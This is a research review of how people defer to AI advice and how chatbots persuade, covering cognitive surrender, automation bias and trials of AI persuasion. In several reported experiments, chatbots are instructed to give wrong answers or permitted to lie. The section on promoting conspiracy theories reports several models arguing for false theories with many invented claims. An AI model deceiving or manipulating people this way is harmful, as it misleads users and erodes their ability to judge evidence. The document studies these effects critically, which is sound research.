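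| 4. Do they accept System 1 or System 2 nudges more? | Unclear; in the meal experiment, people trusted immediate advice slightly more, which could be chance |
| 5. Does FASCAI decide better than people or AI alone? | Untested |
| 6. Do people learn more than by deciding alone? | Untested; in Zhi and colleagues' study, people without AI remembered the most |
| 7. Does FASCAI preserve human agency? | Untested; people do depart from AI advice, but this doesn't show how they decided |

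The closest thing to evidence on the fifth question comes from Swaroop and colleagues, who gave some participants a random mixture of no help, advice first and advice after their own decision. In this group, only people less prone to overreliance were more accurate than both the AI alone and people working without it. A controller might therefore work better if it considered how readily someone accepts wrong advice as well as how often they have been right.

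With the random mixture, which showed recommendations only some of the time, people without time pressure accepted more wrong advice than when they saw a recommendation for every alien. Varying the nudges may therefore change the effect of each, so a designer can't predict how FASCAI will work from experiments that test one nudge at a time.

FASCAI could pass the fifth test without changing how anyone thinks. Suppose half of all cases are routine, and the AI gets 95% of these right while the doctor gets 70%. On the unusual half, the AI gets 55% right and the doctor 75%. Overall, the AI is right 75% of the time and the doctor 72.5%. A controller that gave the routine cases to the AI and the unusual ones to the doctor would be right (95 + 75)/2 = 85% of the time without nudging anyone. To find out whether the nudges add anything, researchers should compare FASCAI with a controller that only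 decides who handles each case.

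## What people do when an AI offers the answer

Ganapini and colleagues want software to decide when people see an AI's advice, but most chatbot users decide for themselves whether to ask for an answer and what to do with it. Shaw and Nave (2026) studied that situation in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* and concluded that people often adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They call this cognitive surrender.

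### A third system outside the head

Dual-process theories describe thinking that happens inside a person. Shaw and Nave's Tri-System Theory adds a System 3, reasoning that happens in software. They describe it as external, automated, driven by data and responsive to its user. Suppose the man with high blood pressure wonders whether a tin of soup contains too much salt. On their theory, he could reach a decision by any of these routes:

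| Route | What the man does |
|---|---|
| Intuition | Thinks the soup looks healthy and buys it |
| Deliberation | Doubts that first impression and works out the salt from the label |
| Cognitive offloading | Asks an AI to convert sodium into salt, then decides for himself |
| Cognitive surrender | Glances at the tin, asks the AI whether to buy it and does what it recommends |
| Autopilot | Lets the AI fill his online basket and never considers the soup |
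| Hybrid | Checks the AI's recommendation before accepting it, or rejects it |

The theory depends mainly on the difference between offloading and surrender. In offloading, a person hands over a limited task, as with a calculator, and keeps control of the reasoning. In surrender, the person also adopts the AI's conclusion. A shopper may ask the AI one question and buy the same soup in either case, so only evidence of how he reached his decision can distinguish the two.

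### A chatbot with hidden instructions

Shaw and Nave gave people seven problems of the kind used in the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared next to each problem, and people could use it or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. The three experiments and a small extra online sample included 1,372 people and 9,593 trials (one person answering one problem).

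Study 1 compared 121 people who worked without AI with 238 who could use the chatbot. Those without AI got 45.8% of problems right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They opened it on slightly more than half of the problems, and when they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong ones 79.8% of the time.

A rough calculation, which is not Shaw and Nave's, shows where the gain came from. When the chatbot was set to be right, people consulted it on 54.4% of problems and followed it on 92.7% of those, which gave them

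0.544 × 0.927 ≈ 50.4%

of all problems right. The other 20.6 points of their 71.0% must have come almost entirely from the 45.6% of problems on which they didn't consult it. Their accuracy on those was therefore about 20.6/45.6 ≈ 45%, nearly the same as without AI. So an unopened chatbot seems to have made no difference. People also can't have saved it mainly for problems they found hard, or they would have done better than usual on the rest.

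The same method works for the chatbot's wrong answers. If people again got about 45% right when they didn't consult the chatbot, they must have got only about 19% right when they did. Without AI they would probably have got about 46% of those problems right. So on roughly 27% of the problems they asked about, the wrong advice led them to miss an answer they would otherwise have got right.

That is a large effect, but much smaller than a reader might infer from the 79.8% figure. People without AI got 54% of the problems wrong, and many of them presumably gave the same tempting answer as the chatbot. If someone would have answered "10 cents" anyway, a chatbot that gives the same answer didn't cause her mistake.

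People were more accurate with this unreliable chatbot than without it. If it is right in a share *q* of cases, their accuracy is 71.0q + 31.5(1 − q), which exceeds the 45.8% they score without it whenever *q* is above about 36%. If half of its answers are right, their accuracy is about 51%. The calculation assumes that people would use a better or worse chatbot in the same way.

### Time pressure, rewards and feedback

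In Study 2, all 485 people could use the chatbot on every problem except one, which was placed at random, and about half had only 30 seconds per problem. On the problem without AI, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who opened the chatbot at least twice, the time limit cut accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the AI was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when the AI was wrong.

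Shaw and Nave conclude that a correct AI reduces the effect of time pressure, but their pooled data do not show this. Across all the experiments, time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 percentage points both when people had no AI and when the AI gave right answers. Frequent users' accuracy did fall less than that of people who opened the chatbot once or never, which dropped from 51.5% to 34.0%. But people chose how much to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

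People with a 30-second limit followed wrong advice about as often as people without one (72.3% and 74.6%). In the pooled analysis, however, time pressure tripled the estimated odds of surrender, or following wrong advice. That analysis compares surrender only with cases in which people rejected the wrong advice and found the right answer, and people with 30 seconds may have had too little time to find it.

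Some of the 450 participants in Study 3 received 20 cents for each right answer, entry into a $20 lottery, and feedback after each problem on whether they had got it right.

| Group | Right without AI | Right when AI was right | Right when AI was wrong | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 20.0% |
| Reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 42.3% |

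People who received rewards and feedback rejected wrong advice twice as often as people who received neither, and they followed right advice slightly more (92.2% compared with 87.6%). They were therefore more selective about which advice they followed. Wrong advice still left them 19 points below what they achieved without AI, compared with 12 points for the other group. Because Shaw and Nave introduced the rewards and feedback together, the experiment can't show which helped.

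Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. In Study 1, confidence averaged 77.0% with the chatbot and 65.3% without it, and did not fall significantly when more of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Accuracy rose by only about 5 points, so people overestimated their accuracy more. In Study 3, people were equally confident whether the AI had been right or wrong.

Trust in AI mattered more than need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys thinking. Across the experiments, people one standard deviation higher in trust had 4.4 times the odds of adopting a wrong answer rather than rejecting it and answering correctly. Those odds were roughly halved for people one standard deviation higher in need for cognition, and almost two thirds lower for people one standard deviation higher in fluid intelligence, as measured by a two-minute test. In Study 1, though, people with a high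 need for cognition mainly consulted the chatbot less, and when they did open it, they weren't reliably better at rejecting its mistakes.

### Whether following an answer shows a lack of thought

Shaw and Nave classify the trials in which people consulted a chatbot that was wrong. They count 73.2% as surrender, because people adopted the wrong answer, and 19.7% as offloading, because people rejected it and answered correctly. In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the problem wrong.

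These labels describe outcomes, not how people reached them. Someone who reads the chatbot's explanation, checks it and makes the same mistake counts as having surrendered. Someone who knows the answer immediately and ignores the chatbot counts as having offloaded, even though they didn't rely on it. Surrender may well be common, but the 73.2% figure doesn't measure how common it is.

Some evidence suggests that people evaluated what they read. In Study 1 they rejected 20.2% of wrong answers and 7.3% of right ones, and *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) also found that people relied on an AI more when it was right. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people who took longer after seeing an AI's recommendation were more likely to change their estimates, and changed them by more. If people mostly adopted advice without thinking, one would expect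 the opposite. But moving a slider to a new estimate also takes time, so the paper warns against reading the result as cause and effect.

People may also have had good reason to trust the chatbot. Someone who expects to solve 46% of the problems alone and thinks the chatbot solves 90% should normally accept its answer. Shaw and Nave agree that surrender can be sensible. Whether people's trust in these experiments was reasonable depends partly on whether they would have stopped trusting the chatbot after seeing it fail.

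Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this directly. Students answered 30 questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth it always argued against the student's own answer, on a question the student had felt unsure about. These are the shares of students who switched to its answer in that last conversation:

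| AI's record in the first four conversations | Students told the right answer each time | Students not told |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Students who learned the right answers adjusted their trust, though many still believed an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row. When students didn't learn the answers, the adviser's record made no difference to their trust. Trust started high and fell with evidence of mistakes. In ordinary use, someone who asks an AI about a diet or a career may wait years to find out whether the advice was good.

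In a further experiment, Jones and colleagues gave 420 students a question that each had answered correctly and felt sure about. They compared a conversation in which the AI argued for the wrong answer with a hint that presented the wrong answer as correct but gave no reasons. The AI won over 42% of students through conversation but only 17% with the hint. If people adopted whatever the AI answered, the hint should have worked about as well, so something in the conversation persuaded them.

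But they did not necessarily judge its arguments well. On questions students felt unsure about, the AI was as persuasive when it argued for a false answer as for a true one. In the first conversations, on questions students felt sure about, it persuaded 84% when right and 57% when wrong, though the later experiment did not clearly repeat this. People seem to notice bad arguments mainly on subjects they already know something about, much as Wood and colleagues found with written messages. A person who has listened carefully but lacks the knowledge to object might look to an observer as if they had surrendered.

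### Beyond trick questions

In Shaw and Nave's experiments, the faulty chatbot gave the wrong answer that people tend to think of first on Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) problems. In ordinary use, an AI's mistakes may not match a person's first thought. CRT problems are also easy to check.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, used questions without either feature. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They could always decline to answer, and the AI's answers were nearly always wrong.

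In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat with pre-recorded AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. When nothing was at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with it got 9.2%, so the AI's answers must have replaced some that people would have got right. In the experiment that measured confidence, people averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

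Financial stakes helped only a little. In the third of the main studies, some people gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and were reminded of this with every question. Those without AI declined 41% of the questions, got 27% right and 32% wrong, and lost about 3 cents over the six questions. Those with AI declined 8%, got 16% right and 76% wrong, and lost about 36 cents. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, people facing the same stakes declined 7%.

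Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain these results, because the advice was usually wrong. But whether delegating was sensible depends on what people believed when they answered. If a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, answering is worthwhile whenever a person thinks the AI is more than 50% likely to be right, and many people probably expected it to know about films. The experiments show that the pattern extends beyond trick questions, but not whether people stopped thinking or misjudged what the AI was likely to know.

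In an experiment from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 667 people worked on 11 fraction problems, some with GPT-5 available, and then on three more without it. On those last three, people who had used AI gave up more readily and did worse. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) interprets a similar loss of knowledge among students as a sign of cognitive surrender, because calculators had saved time without such a loss. Lack of practice could also explain it, since students learn little from problems a tutor solves for them, even when they have good reason to trust the tutor.

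### Automation bias, System 0 and System 3

Much of this behavior is automation bias, which Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described in 1996 as the tendency to rely on an automated aid in place of other information. It leads to two kinds of error. A doctor makes an error of omission if she misses a dangerous combination of drugs because the software gave no warning, and an error of commission if she prescribes the wrong drug because the software recommended it.

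Shaw and Nave argue that automation bias concerns particular errors, whereas cognitive surrender is a broader dependence in which people stop deliberating altogether. But they measured how often people followed wrong recommendations, which is an error of commission. The result of Study 3 also had a precedent in research on automation bias. Marcoccia and colleagues point to work from 2000 in which Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick reduced such errors by holding people accountable for accuracy.

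Shaw and Nave designed Study 3 partly to show that surrender is more than a quick rule such as "the AI is usually right". They reasoned that feedback should weaken such a rule by showing people when they had gone wrong. Feedback and rewards together did make people rely on the chatbot less, but they still followed more than half of its wrong answers. This result is hard to interpret because nobody saw more than six answers from the chatbot, and anyone who had used chatbots for years might reasonably give more weight to that experience.

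A further problem with the term "System 3" is that it refers to something a person consults, while Systems 1 and 2 are kinds of thinking that a person does. A person still has to use fast or slow thinking to accept System 3's answer, so explaining what happens in her head still requires the older distinction. By the same logic, a doctor or an encyclopedia could be a system too. The theory also has a route for accepting advice, one for checking it and one for rejecting it, so it is hard to think of a result that would count against it.

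The theory's third system would be justified if people treated an AI's answer differently from the same answer from another source. To test this, researchers could show people the same wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem and attribute it to a chatbot, a maths teacher or an answer key. They could also ask people a week later who had worked out the answer, since Shaw and Nave suggest that people may come to regard an AI's reasoning as their own. Jones and colleagues made a partial comparison in their fourth experiment, in which language models persuaded people in 83% of conversations and human advisers did so in 65%. But the models' messages were about four times as long, so the difference may be due to the messages themselves rather than their source.

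Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues had instead proposed a "System 0" in *The case for human–AI interaction as system 0 thinking* (2024). It is a layer of AI that processes information before people start to think about it, and people still have to work out what the information means. For example, a search tool might pick which salt trials the man sees. He could then study those trials carefully and still reach a mistaken conclusion because the tool had left out the others.

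System 0 therefore points to an influence that Shaw and Nave's experiments couldn't detect, because every participant saw the whole problem. It also suggests that making people think harder has limits as a remedy, because careful thought can't recover evidence they never saw. But it adds little to Tri-System Theory's account of what happens when a chatbot supplies the answer, and Shaw and Nave cite it for their autopilot route. Teachers have begun to use the newer label, System 3. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Education*, for instance, recommends training students to monitor how System 3 affects their clinical reasoning.

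### Arguing less with a machine

A person may also defer to an AI because arguing with it seems pointless. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on this by the marketing researcher Geoff Tomaino and a colleague, S. Jung. People discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a partner who disagreed. Some believed the partner was an AI and others believed it was a person. A language model wrote the replies in both cases, so the groups differed only in what they believed about their partner.

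People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a human. Many said this was because AI can't really hold an opinion or because its position is fixed in advance. Tomaino concludes that people see little point in arguing with an AI, and that they become more open to its view because they don't defend their own.

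According to the elaboration likelihood model (ELM), objections help people resist a message, so people who think of fewer objections should be easier to persuade. But people can think of an objection without typing it. To find out whether they thought less or only wrote less, researchers could ask them afterwards to list everything that went through their minds.

Other studies disagree about how much an AI label matters. In a debate experiment reported by the magazine Reason, people moved further towards their opponent's position when they believed the opponent was an AI. But people formed that belief themselves, so finding the arguments persuasive may have made them more likely to suspect an AI. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, in Tech Policy Press, found little evidence that ChatGPT persuaded people because it was an AI. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports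 that such conversations worked whether or not people recognised their partner as an AI. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, about half of the people with a human adviser wrongly thought the adviser was an AI, and this made no significant difference to how often they changed their answers.

The type of question may explain some of the disagreement. Nobody can look up whether mornings are better for exercise, so the outcome depends heavily on how hard each side argues. A physics question has a right answer, and someone who doesn't know it has little to argue with, whoever the partner is. Tomaino's explanation would be easy to test by telling people that an AI will change its position when given a good argument. If the explanation is right, people should then argue with the AI more and agree with it less.

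## Chatbots that persuade with large amounts of evidence

The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiments gave an answer and a short explanation. A language model can also respond to every objection with hundreds of words of statistics, dates and examples. Several teams have tested whether this changes people's minds, and it often does. It is less clear whether people weigh the evidence or are impressed by how much of it there is.

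### Answering people's own reasons

Many psychologists have thought that conspiracy theories satisfy needs, such as a wish for certainty or control, and that believers therefore ignore evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier corrections had just been too general. Two people may believe in the same plot for different reasons, and a leaflet that answers one of them won't move the other. So they had GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, argue with each believer individually:

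1. The person described a conspiracy theory they believed and gave their evidence for it.
2. The model summarised the theory, and the person rated their belief in the summary from 0 to 100.
3. The model received the person's reasons and rating, and tried to change their mind over three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes. A control group discussed something unrelated with the model.
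4. Everyone rated the summary again. In the first of two experiments, they did so once more after 10 days and after two months.

Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. In both, people who discussed their theory lost about a fifth of their initial belief. In the first experiment, 27% of them ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Belief did not change significantly over the next two months. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up, but even if they had all returned to their original beliefs, the average reduction would have been 12.7 points.

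The conversations also worked on people who said the theory was extremely important to how they saw the world, though the effect was smaller (5.8 points). These are the kind of committed believers Lieto had in mind.

In 2026 *Science*, which had published the paper, warned readers about problems with its data. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers reported that the corrected results matched the originals in direction, significance and approximate size. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released a corrected dataset in September 2026. It covers 2,044 people with complete ratings, and its summary again gives a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months. The figures of 16.8 and 12.3 points predate the correction,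 so they may change slightly.

Independent replications are more reassuring than a reanalysis by the original team. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the result in two of their own experiments.

### What the conversation could do without

*Just the facts* describes an experiment that helps separate the effect of a chatbot's facts from the effect of its friendliness and attention. Each of 1,297 people had one of eight versions of the debunking conversation, including versions that removed the facts or the rapport. The effect survived most of the changes, but it depended on the facts. This doesn't show that anyone examined the facts, because statistics could also persuade people who were merely impressed by them.

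*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that, in a test with 955 people, debunking also worked when people took the AI for a human, so the effect can't depend entirely on a belief that machines are objective. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. The AI tailored its arguments either to the information people gave or to their values. The two versions worked about equally well, and both did better than a plain statement that the claim was wrong. However, the AI fact-checked people's claims in both versions, so the study doesn't show that an appeal to values can replace facts.

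Evidence seems to persuade people more when a chatbot presents it in conversation. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 assassination attempt on Donald Trump. A five-turn conversation reduced conspiracy beliefs by 0.38 standard deviations more than a static fact sheet did. This may be because a conversation can answer the reader's own doubts, or because it usually contains more facts than a fact sheet. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that chatbots can now counter such theories as they emerge, before people become attached to them.

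### Which ways of arguing work in politics

The largest set of trials concerns political opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models. Each model argued for a position on one of 707 issues, and people rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. This let the researchers compare many possible ways to make an AI more persuasive:

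| Change to the AI | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Choosing each reply with a second model trained to predict which will persuade (open models) | 2.3 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Next best of the eight instructions | 1.4 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
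| Information about the person | 0.4 |

The eight instructions included several techniques from psychology. In moral reframing, the AI connects its position to the person's moral values. In deep canvassing, it draws out the person's views and listens before it argues. Both techniques did significantly worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

Personalization had a small effect with every method the researchers tried, even when they trained models on people's age, politics and stated reasons. Every chatbot in the political trials could respond to what people said during the conversation, so the trials measured the benefit of knowing about someone in advance. A person with a strong objection will usually mention it anyway. The small effect is therefore consistent with the idea behind the conspiracy experiments, in which the AI answered each person's own reasons.

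Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the claims in each conversation that someone could check, such as "waiting lists fell by a third". They call this count information density. Each additional claim went with 0.30 points more persuasion. In the most persuasive combinations of model, instruction and training, the AI made 22.1 claims per conversation and shifted opinions by 15.9 points, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 9.4 points. If claims cause persuasion at a constant rate, the extra ones would account for

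(22.1 − 5.6) × 0.30 ≈ 5.0

of the 6.5 points between them. The estimate is rough. The correlation between claims and persuasion across the eight instructions was 0.76, but with so few instructions to compare, the plausible range ran from 0.05 to 0.99.

When the chatbots made more claims, a smaller share of them was accurate. Overall, an AI fact-checker rated 81% of claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professionals. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. That works out to about 6.6 inaccurate claims and 15.5 accurate ones per conversation, compared with averages of about 0.9 and 4.7.

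Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the false claims are a by-product of saying more and don't add persuasive power. As support, they report that a model told to make up information was no more persuasive than one told to use facts. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, which is too little to show much about how false claims affect persuasion.

### AI against trained persuaders

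In a 2025 meta-analysis, Hölbling and colleagues estimated that language models and human persuaders differed in persuasiveness by an average of 0.02 standard deviations, with a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.09. They noted that this average could hide differences between settings, and live conversation with recent models is one setting where the result differs.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, who didn't know whether their partner was a person or an AI. In the first three, the partner argued for one of ten positions on British policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten positions they expected to argue best. The top performers in most groups could win up to £1,000.

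| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with the AI to study | 9.7 | 4.1 |

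The coaching let 43 of the debaters talk to the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more facts. Their persuasiveness rose by about one point, which could be chance. Among participants who had opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various human groups.

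The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to the AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. Because the sums were so small, the result may not carry over to a monthly donation.

These results don't show that AI would win in a courtroom or in a doorstep conversation. Everyone was typing to a stranger, which favours whoever types fastest. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting, so the debaters couldn't insert prepared paragraphs.

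### What happened when the AI slowed down

To see whether speed and length explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues made it keep to the debaters' pace:

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds to reply | Checkable claims per conversation | Lead over coached debaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 294 | Under 1 | About 37 | 4.1 points |
| AI at human pace | 55 | 92 | About 12 | 0.0 points |
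| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | About 5 (calculated) | – |

The slower AI did no better than the debaters. Participants also rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, each by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell by about half as much. The researchers conclude that the AI's advantage comes from how much information it can deliver. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness.

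Persuasiveness seems to depend on the total number of claims, so calling this "density" is misleading. The unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation (294 × 6.5), with about 2 claims per 100 words. At human pace, it wrote about 350 words, with more than 3 claims per 100, and was less persuasive.

Even the total number of claims doesn't fully explain the result. The slower AI made 12 claims to the coached debaters' 5, yet only matched them. For the AI, going from 12 claims to 37, about 1.6 doublings, added 4.2 points, or 2.6 points per doubling. At that rate, the slower AI should have led the debaters by more than 3 points, because it made about 1.3 doublings more claims. Its actual lead was 0.0, with a plausible range from −1.7 to 1.6. The debaters' claims were apparently more persuasive on average, perhaps because they chose better ones or explained them well.

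The experiment also changed reply speed and length together. People have time to think of objections during a 92-second wait, but little when a 294-word reply arrives at once. Researchers could separate the effects of speed and length by adding one AI that sends long replies after 92 seconds and another that sends short replies immediately. If long replies persuade as well after the delay as they do without it, lack of time to object can't explain the AI's lead.

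### Using the same method to promote conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI that persuades with facts does better when the facts support its position. Each of the 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against it. In most versions, the chatbot had permission to lie. Fact-checks rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

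| Chatbot | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |

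When GPT-4o was free to lie, the size of its effect on belief did not differ significantly between arguing for a theory and arguing against it. People who heard the case for the theory rated the arguments as stronger than people who heard the case against (4.1 compared with 3.8 out of 5), and their trust in AI rose more. A fifth model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories and often argued against them, and belief fell by 14.0 points among the people whose belief it had been told to raise.

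The unsafeguarded GPT-4o produced large changes in belief more often when it argued for the truth, a difference that averages don't show. Among people who heard the case against their theory, 16% moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

The instruction to be accurate worked in two ways. In about 15% of conversations, the chatbot gave up promoting the theory and often ended up arguing against it, which lowered belief by 14.4 points. If *x* is the average change when it did promote the theory,

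0.85x − 0.15 × 14.4 = 4.6

so x ≈ 8. Accurate arguments for a theory therefore still raised belief by about 8 points, compared with 11.9 for the ordinary model. The chatbot could mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. It might, for example, truthfully list secret experiments that a government once ran in order to suggest that it is running one now.

People's beliefs did not directly determine what they were willing to say in public. In the last experiment, 1,272 people wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. The share who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points after they heard the case against it. After they heard the case for it, the share rose by about 9 points with either Claude or Grok, but neither rise was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about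 what they share because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. If so, many people could still be cautious about a claim after a chatbot had made them more inclined to believe it.

### Whether people weigh the evidence or count it

Language models tend to argue like this even when nobody asks them to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, using questions from Reddit. One of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled the persuasive techniques in the replies. Logical appeals appeared in 69% of the models' replies but only 23% of human replies to the same questions. Humans relied more on negative emotion and personal testimony. The models often led with encouragement only when the topic was mental health.

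These messages consist of arguments, so they seem to persuade by the central route of the elaboration likelihood model (ELM), but the audit classified only what the models wrote and can't show how people read it. Suppose a chatbot sends the man with high blood pressure 37 claims about salt. He might compare them with what he knows and conclude that most of them hold up. He might also skim them and assume that anyone with so much to say must be right, in which case the number of arguments would act as a cue.

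He could also respond to the number of claims without being impressed by it. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of being the one that answers his particular doubt. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

for *n* claims, which is 46% for 12 claims and 85% for 37. In this case he ignores most of what he reads but thinks carefully about the claim that matters to him. Hackenburg and colleagues say that their 2026 data can't distinguish this from the other explanations, so a link between claims and persuasion doesn't settle how people were thinking. Three other tests could help:

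| Test | If people weigh the evidence | If the volume impresses them | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distract people as they read | Good and poor arguments become more alike in effect | Little change | Only indirect |
| Make the arguments weaker but keep their number | The effect shrinks or reverses | Little change | Mixed |
| Ask again later | Much of the effect remains | Most of it fades | Differs by topic |

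None of these trials distracted people on purpose. The closest evidence comes from an extra experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, which recruited participants from a survey company whose respondents tend to be inattentive. Their belief fell by 11.0 points, almost as much as the 12.3 points in the second main experiment. The difference would probably be bigger if the effect depended on careful reading. But the plausible range for the drop was wide, from 5.9 to 16.1 points, and having to answer in a conversation may hold the attention of people who would skim a questionnaire.

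The evidence on weak arguments seems at first to favour making more claims. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The share of a conversation partner's statements that was false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people thought the partner had lied. The AI also outperformed human persuaders by more among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points compared with 5.4), which fits Wood and colleagues' finding that knowledge helps people resist a message.

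But a false claim can still be a strong argument. If a chatbot invents a trial in which 10,000 people ate less salt and had half as many strokes, a careful reader who can't look it up should find it convincing. These political and conspiracy trials included nothing like the arguments that people could recognise as weak in the exam experiment by Petty and colleagues, such as an anecdote about a friend. The trials show that people are poor at detecting false claims during a conversation, but they don't show that people aren't thinking.

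The accuracy instruction provides a better test because it weakened the case for a conspiracy theory without greatly reducing the amount of evidence. Ordinary GPT-4o made 12.6 relevant claims per conversation and the accurate version made 12.0, averaged over both sides of the argument. When the accurate version did promote the theory, it was about a third less persuasive. People therefore seem to respond to what the claims say as well as to how many there are. Part of the drop could still come from volume, if the accurate version found fewer claims that supported the theory. Invented evidence may also be more dramatic.

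After the unsafeguarded chatbot had promoted a theory, a second conversation that rebutted its false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its original level. This drop does little to show whether people were weighing the evidence. They may have changed their minds because they learned that the evidence was invented, or because they side with whichever long message they read last.

How long the change lasts is the prediction researchers have tested best. The ELM implies that opinions survive longer when people have examined the arguments, and the results depend on the subject:

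| Conversation | Time until follow-up | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| AI against a conspiracy theory (2024) | 2 months | Nearly all |
| GPT-4o on British politics (2025) | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| AI on British politics (2026) | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| Humans on British politics (2026) | 5 to 10 months | 5% |

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that if the AI's long, fast messages had discouraged thought, its effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders' effect, but it didn't. The comparison is too imprecise to show much. The AI's remaining effect was between 0.4 and 3.3 points out of an original 12.9, or 3% to 26%. The humans' could have been between 0 and 1.9 points out of 7.3, or 0% to 26%. Both lost most of their original effect, and they may have kept about the same share. The increase in donations had also disappeared about four and a half months later, when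 the researchers offered people a new bonus.

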